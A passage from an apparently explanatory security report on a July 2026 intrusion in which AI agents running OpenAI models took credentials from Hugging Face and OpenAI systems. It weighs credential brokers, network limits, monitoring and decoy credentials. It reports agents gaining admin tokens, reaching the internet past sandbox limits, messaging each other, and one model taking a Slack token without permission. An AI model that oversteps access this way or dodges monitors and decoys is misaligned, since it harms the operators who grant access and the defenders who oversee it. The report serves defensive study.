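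Microsoft found that 51% of the workload identities it observed in production were inactive. These identities have no stored key to leak, but an intruder who takes over a program that can use them gains their permissions, and Microsoft adds that this use looks like a routine request in the logs. It also warns that one program serving an AI model can hold several kinds of credential, including tokens for internal services and for the systems that build software. Taking over that program gives an intruder all of them, even if none is in a public file.

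### Adoption and results

Long-lived credentials are still the norm, including in the MCP servers that connect agents to tools. GitGuardian's 2026 report found long-lived secrets in 60.4% of identities, its term for the accounts that people and programs use.

Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, reports that more than 13,000 projects on PyPI voluntarily adopted workload identity after it became available in April 2023. That figure is now old, and those projects were a small share of the hundreds of thousands on PyPI.

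There is little evidence of how much difference adoption has made. Alpha-Omega says that crates.io changed its system because attackers could use an exposed token before it was revoked, even though GitHub was already scanning for leaked tokens. Larson also argues that short-lived tokens leave thieves less time. Both explain why the change should help, but neither compares the number of stolen tokens or hijacked packages before and after it. Such a comparison would be difficult because projects that volunteer for a new security measure are probably more careful than the rest.

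### What narrow permissions stopped in July 2026

The July intrusion gives more direct evidence because the logs record which requests Hugging Face's systems refused. In one case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took over a dataset worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine the worker ran on. OpenAI reports that these credentials let the agent read information only about that machine and the worker. When the agent tried to list more of the cluster or read its stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests.

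An agent running OpenAI's internal research model got much further from a similar starting point. The machine's limited credentials kept the agent from getting the cluster's secrets directly, but the storage service's broad permissions gave it another way to reach them.

Delinea lists other refusals from Hugging Face's timeline. The permissions on the machines' cloud role blocked every attempt to change cloud resources, and Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations involving its credential store and the clusters' keys. The attempts to change resources were only tests, so blocking them shows that the permissions would have held but doesn't show that they prevented damage. The 84 denials are stronger evidence because the agents were looking for more credentials, though Delinea doesn't say what they would have gained.

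Delinea also credits Hugging Face's rules with stopping an attack on its automated build system. This is doubtful, because OpenAI's later report says an agent did get the build system to run a program. At most, the rules stopped the agents from doing more with the system.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* emphasises what the permissions failed to stop, since nearly every step after the agents could run code relied on valid credentials or existing permissions. This is consistent with Delinea's list, because the agents made thousands of attempts and needed only a few to work. It also means that narrowing most permissions may achieve little if a few powerful ones remain.

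On July 9, agents got OpenAI's internal software store to issue them year-long access tokens without logging in. They then tried to gain administrator rights and failed. A year is far too long for such a token, but a long-lived token is less dangerous when it permits little. The agents became administrators four days later, after using a different flaw to steal the store's signing key.

### The shared credential that OpenAI removed

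OpenAI had tried removing a credential before the break-in at Hugging Face. It had given many of its research tasks the same credential for the internal software store so that agents could download packages. On June 26, agents used this credential and a flaw in how the store renewed tokens to get an administrator's token. They then created their own administrator accounts and ran commands in the store until it stopped working on July 4.

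On July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new tasks and blocked the flawed function. This seemed to work at first, and on July 6 the rebuilt store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI restarted its security tests on July 7, and at 12:06 a.m. on July 8 an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page on the internet.

The agents had found another flaw in the store, which let them reach the internet without the old credential. But they didn't regain administrator access until July 13, so OpenAI's changes may have kept them out of those accounts for a week. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was due to removing the credential.

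Giving each task its own credential probably wouldn't have prevented the attack in June, because the flaw turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's. But separate credentials would have made it easier to identify the task responsible and cut off only that task.

### Attackers who act within minutes

Attackers can act before a short-lived credential expires. In Codatus's test on GitHub, an outsider used a planted key after six minutes. In November 2025, an intruder went from a stolen AWS key to administrator access in eight minutes. A one-hour credential would still have worked in both cases if its owner had just created it.

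If a one-hour credential is equally likely to leak at any moment in its life, it has half an hour left on average when it leaks, and a 90% chance of still working six minutes later. After 17 minutes, the average time to first use in Entro Labs' test, the chance is 72%. According to Delinea, the shortest lifetime AWS allows for temporary credentials of this kind is 15 minutes. With that lifetime, the chances fall to 60% after six minutes and zero after 17.

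Hourly expiry is therefore weak protection against the fastest thieves on GitHub, but it helps much more against people who find a credential days or years later. If a company leaks ten one-hour credentials a month, each with half an hour left, it has a usable credential in public for at most five hours that month.

If the credentials in the paste archive and the public dataset had expired after an hour, OpenAI's agents would almost certainly have found no working ones there. However, the agents could have obtained most of what these credentials gave them in other ways.

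Even inside Hugging Face, the agents sometimes used credentials more than a day after finding them. According to the times OpenAI reported, they found the private key for Hugging Face's code service at 19:32 on July 11 but didn't download the source code until 29 hours later. They took the VPN key that same evening and added the Modal customer's application to the network almost 27 hours later, though they had added other machines sooner. Credentials that lasted an hour would have expired by then, but the agents still controlled machines inside Hugging Face and might have been able to read the replacements.

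Expiry is more useful once the defenders have removed the intruder. Delinea argues that companies with long-lived, shared credentials have to replace all of them after an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, because they can't prove which ones the intruder reached. If Hugging Face's credentials had lasted an hour, any copies the agents kept would have stopped working on their own. Delinea sells a product that issues short-lived credentials, but its argument applies to those from any source. It also acknowledges that some permanent credentials have to remain behind the short-lived ones.

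A thief can also use a short-lived credential to create a longer-lived one if the stolen credential's permissions allow it, as the AWS intruder did in November 2025 and OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Credentials therefore need narrow permissions as well as short lives, and few programs need permission to create keys or users.

Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials do not restrain someone who has stolen a signing key. OpenAI says that the agents that regained administrator access to its software store on July 19 did not need to keep hidden software running there, because they could make a new administrator token at any time.

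## Credential brokers, network limits and decoy credentials

An agent that holds a narrow, short-lived credential can still copy it into a log or a message before it expires. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the credential away from the agent. Owners can also limit where a program may connect, and watch for signs that someone has taken a credential or tried to use one.

### How a credential broker works

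A broker is a trusted component that adds the credential to an agent's request, so that the agent never holds it. Kenney and colleagues describe the one that their company, Corvic, sells. The owner sets up a connection for each service, which records the service's address, the credential, and the part of the request where the credential belongs. After that, a request works as follows:

1. The agent's code receives a list of connection names, without any credentials.
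2. The code picks a connection, such as the one for GitHub, and sends a request that contains no credential.
3. The broker compares the request's destination with the address recorded for that connection.
4. If they match, the broker adds the credential and passes the request on.
5. The agent receives GitHub's reply.

The third step protects the credential when someone tricks the agent. If a hostile web page causes the agent to send a request to a thief's server, the request arrives without the credential.

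Storing a secret on a settings page protects it less than using a broker, which keeps the key out of the program, because the program still receives the secret and can print it. Many of the agent skills that Chen and colleagues tested printed theirs.

### The September 2026 test

Kenney and colleagues tested their product on September 27, 2026, with one connection to GitHub and another to FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database. They ran code where an agent's code would run and made 16 security checks, having decided beforehand what result each should give. The product passed all 16.

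In one check, the code queried GitHub to find which account it was using, and GitHub recognised the account even though the code had no credential. This check was necessary because a machine with no network connection would have passed most of the others. The code also searched its 20 environment variables and 12 files where programs often keep credentials, and found none.

Other checks tested whether the broker would send a credential to the wrong place. The code contacted three websites that repeat back what they receive, and none returned a credential. It also contacted OpenAI's service, which rejected the request because it contained no key, so the broker had not sent the GitHub credential there either.

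The FRED connection failed because FRED requires the key in the web address, and the connection's settings made the broker put it elsewhere in the request. FRED returned a missing-key error, and no credential leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether a connection worked, so that this kind of failure would count as neither a pass nor a fail on security. Still, a developer whose connection fails may be tempted to paste the key into the code.

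Kenney and colleagues ran sixteen checks on their own product, which is weak evidence about brokers in general. They call the test small and say it is not a certification. They didn't test what happens when a website redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker controls the service that legitimately receives the credential. They also didn't verify how the product encrypts stored credentials or isolates customers from one another. They list independent penetration testing as future work.

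### What a broker leaves open

An agent can misuse access without holding the key. If the GitHub credential permits deleting repositories, an agent can ask the broker to send a deletion request, and GitHub will accept it. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but the small reduction for excess permissions makes sense because a broker doesn't change what the credential permits.

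Kenney and colleagues also gave a fairly high remaining score, 12 out of 25, to hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads. They recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, fixed rules outside the model about which requests to allow, and a person's approval for actions such as deletion. A broker that refused all deletion requests would protect the repositories even if the GitHub credential permitted deletion. The September test included no such rules.

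In the July intrusion, a broker might have helped most in the first hours, when the agents could read files on a Hugging Face worker but not yet run commands. If the worker had held no credentials, the agents would have had none to share. Once they could run commands, they could have sent requests through the broker as the worker did, but only while they controlled the worker.

A broker like Corvic's would have needed more development to cover every credential on that worker. It adds credentials to web requests, but a program uses an AWS key to calculate a signature and usually sends a database password over a different kind of connection.

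A broker also holds many credentials in one place, so an intruder who took it over could use every connection it had. Storing keys together carried a similar risk at Hugging Face, where the agents got 136 keys from one stored object.

### Limits on where a program can connect

Owners can let a program contact only the addresses they have approved. This makes it harder for someone who hijacks the program to send credentials out or use the machine to attack others.

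OpenAI already limited its test machines' network access before the July intrusion. OpenAI says the machines downloaded software from an internal store instead of public sites, and some tasks could also read web pages through a controlled service. The limits blocked at least one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but agents then reached it through shared services that had wider access than they did.

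OpenAI has since narrowed or removed outbound access across its research systems. It now prohibits high-risk tasks from reaching the internet, directly or through another system. The only exception is a service that supplies stored copies of web content. OpenAI enforces these limits with separate controls around the agent's own environment and around the wider group of machines, so that one flaw should not defeat both.

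OpenAI is also trying to prevent a hijacked program from changing the limits. On July 19, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public entry points to OpenAI's network, which may have exposed part of its research infrastructure to the internet. The limits therefore depend on keeping agents from obtaining credentials that can remove them.

Blocking only suspicious sites would not have been enough, because according to noze, the agents passed commands and data through public text-sharing sites, file-sharing sites and Hugging Face itself, all of which have good reputations. A list of approved sites would have blocked many of these. But Hugging Face's workers process files from Hugging Face, so their list would probably have had to include Hugging Face, which the agents were using to send commands to those workers.

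Tailscale, whose network the agents joined with a stolen key, says records of network traffic could have reduced the risk. Such records can reveal an unfamiliar machine, but they don't block anything. They also help investigators afterwards. noze reports that Hugging Face used them to rule out large-scale copying from its internal database.

### The credential service inside a cloud machine

Cloud providers run a service inside their networks that gives each rented machine temporary credentials. Programs on the machine request them from a fixed internal address, so the customer doesn't have to store a permanent key. But unless the customer prevents it, any program on the machine can request these credentials. A firewall between the customer's network and the internet doesn't stop these requests because they stay inside the provider's network.

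In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials in this way from the machines running Hugging Face's hijacked workers, and used them to request tokens for a more privileged service. noze reports that Hugging Face did not block its workloads from reaching the credential service until after the intrusion. An earlier block would have kept the agents from getting these credentials, but they would still have had the AWS keys from the worker's environment variables and the worker's own token.

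The block breaks programs that relied on the machine's credentials until each has its own identity. In the Corvic test, the code could not reach Amazon's or Google's credential service. Kenney and colleagues note that their requests timed out, which doesn't prove that the services would always be unreachable.

### Alerts that nobody combined

Hugging Face's two accounts of how it detected the intrusion differ in emphasis. On July 16, the company credited a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and said that connecting several signals had revealed the intrusion. In its July 27 timeline, noze reports, the company acknowledged that several tools had produced signals but that it had not raised their severity as it should have. Nobody had connected the signals while the attack was in progress.

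Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. The agents first read a worker's secrets early on Saturday, July 11, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. It also tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will run, which should make it harder for a hijacked worker to start one with full control of a machine.

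The volume of activity also made it hard to tell which credentials the agents had taken. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding the traffic. Revoking only the credentials found by that search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Hugging Face used AI models for this analysis and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Commercial models refused to process the attack material, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Willison (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

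OpenAI had warnings too. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were leaving each other messages, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Better detection would not have helped at that point, because staff had the alert but misjudged its importance.

OpenAI now monitors models' written reasoning and actions more widely and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement with hindsight, and it depends on staff acting differently than they did in June.

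### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential has no legitimate use and raises an alarm when someone tries it. This makes its alerts easier to interpret than ordinary ones, which legitimate programs can also trigger by scanning networks or reading files. Researchers used decoys of this kind when they planted AWS keys on GitHub to measure how soon strangers would try them.

Decoy credentials are older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with setting out four types of decoy data: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest later proposed adding fake passwords to a password database, so that anyone who stole the database and tried one would reveal the theft. The Canarytokens service then made it easy for anyone to create decoys.

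A decoy credential triggers an alert even if the thief only checks whether it works. On July 10, an OpenAI agent checked the permissions of 14 Hugging Face tokens from a public dataset. If one of them had been a monitored decoy, the check could have warned someone the day before the break-in. But public decoys also attract strangers and security companies, as Codatus found on GitHub, so a decoy inside a private system gives a clearer warning.

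OpenAI's plans after the intrusion include "deception-based tripwires" and automated tests of whether its security controls still work. It hasn't said whether the tripwires will be credentials, fake services or something else.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that combines decoys with a form of broker. The software that runs the agent's tools holds the real credentials, while the model receives only decoys. A decoy in the model's output is a sign that someone may have tricked the model into revealing secrets. The prototype doesn't cover credentials that an agent passes directly to a tool, though agents often use credentials this way.

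### Tests of decoys against AI agents

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether AI agents use decoys and whether decoys prevent theft. Ghifiardi built a mock records service with a debugging page that exposed a working key, then told an agent to obtain the protected records.

In the first experiment, Ghifiardi left the real key in place and put decoys elsewhere, including a decoy key in a fake backup file. The agent found the real key, copied the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. He ran only one session with each of two decoy arrangements, but the result illustrates why decoys can fail, since an agent that already has a working key has no need to look for another.

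He then compared three versions of the service, running 20 sessions on each with a smaller model.

| What the debugging page contained | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the service blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A working key | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing, because the page was gone | 0 | 0 |
| A decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft, and the decoy didn't protect the records any further. The decoy did identify the attacker in 19 sessions and let the service block that client for 15 minutes. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but tried a credential the service didn't recognise, so the alarm didn't go off.

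The instructions told the agent where to look, so these sessions don't show how often an agent would find a decoy by itself. Both models were also far smaller than leading models, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters.

Ghifiardi also tested how quickly an alarm could lead to a block. On a Google Cloud machine, a program playing the attacker logged in to a decoy service. The records service refused the program's next request within 303 milliseconds, even though the program held a valid key, and kept serving a legitimate program. This was a single measurement on a small test system, but it suggests that an automatic response can be much faster than the hours AWS took to restrict leaked keys in Codatus's test.

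In another experiment with several agents, the service blocked three attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after giving them the decoy. It refused 58 later requests from them and did not block the other agents.

One legitimate agent also took a decoy. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and ignored it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took a Slack token without permission in a simulated task, could plausibly make the first agent's mistake.

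An alarm set off by a company's own agent is still useful, because the agent has tried a credential nobody gave it. But the company shouldn't assume it has an intruder, and permanently cutting off the agent could stop legitimate work. Ghifiardi recommends a response that affects only one client and is easy to reverse.

### Whether agents recognise decoys

SANS's *SEC536* recommends using decoys widely, arguing that agents can't easily tell fake credentials and systems from real ones. The evidence on fake systems is mixed. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified well-known types of decoy machine in 97% of cases when its prompt listed signs to look for, but in only 19% when it didn't.

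Attackers can easily add such a list to a prompt, so the lower figure may not last. The test also used freely available decoy software, whose telltale signs anyone can study. A decoy credential can look exactly like a real one, but the account behind it may reveal that it is a decoy, as Unit 42 found with planted AWS keys.

Agents sometimes act on a trap even after saying that they have recognised it, according to research by Prinos and colleagues cited in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). The paper's own design places traps in a web application and sends anyone identified as an attacker to an isolated copy, where a successful attack does not harm the real application.

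### Costs and failures compared

The main costs of these measures are staff time and lost convenience, and each measure can fail in a different way.

| Measure | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Setting up and testing a connection for every service | An agent misuses a permitted action, or an intruder takes over the broker |
| Limits on outbound connections | Approving every site that a program needs | A permitted service passes the traffic on |
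| Blocking the machine's credential service | Giving each program its own identity | The intruder finds another credential on the machine |
| Combining alerts | Keeping staff on call and pausing work for false alarms | The alerts stay separate, or staff dismiss them |
| Decoy credentials | Keeping track of decoys and answering alarms | The intruder never tries one, or a legitimate agent does |

A broker failure can be much more serious than a decoy failure, because the owner has given the broker all the credentials, while a failed decoy usually leaves the owner as protected as before.

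### Published guidance on agents' access

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covered agents' credentials in its 2025 recommendations for language-model applications. As Kenney and colleagues summarise them, developers should handle privileged operations in ordinary code instead of showing tokens to the model, and give each tool the fewest permissions it needs. An agent should also act with the permissions of the person it is working for, so that users' agents don't all share one administrator account. In a separate list of risks for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, OWASP warns about long-lived tokens and secrets left in a model's memory or logs.

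Kenney and colleagues also cite three publications by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two cover attacks on AI systems, including hostile instructions hidden in content that a model reads. The third describes a general approach to access control in which a system checks all requests, even those from inside the network. Kenney and colleagues conclude that the guidance from NIST and OWASP supports keeping credentials away from the model and checking its actions separately. They have a commercial interest in the first recommendation, but OWASP makes it too.
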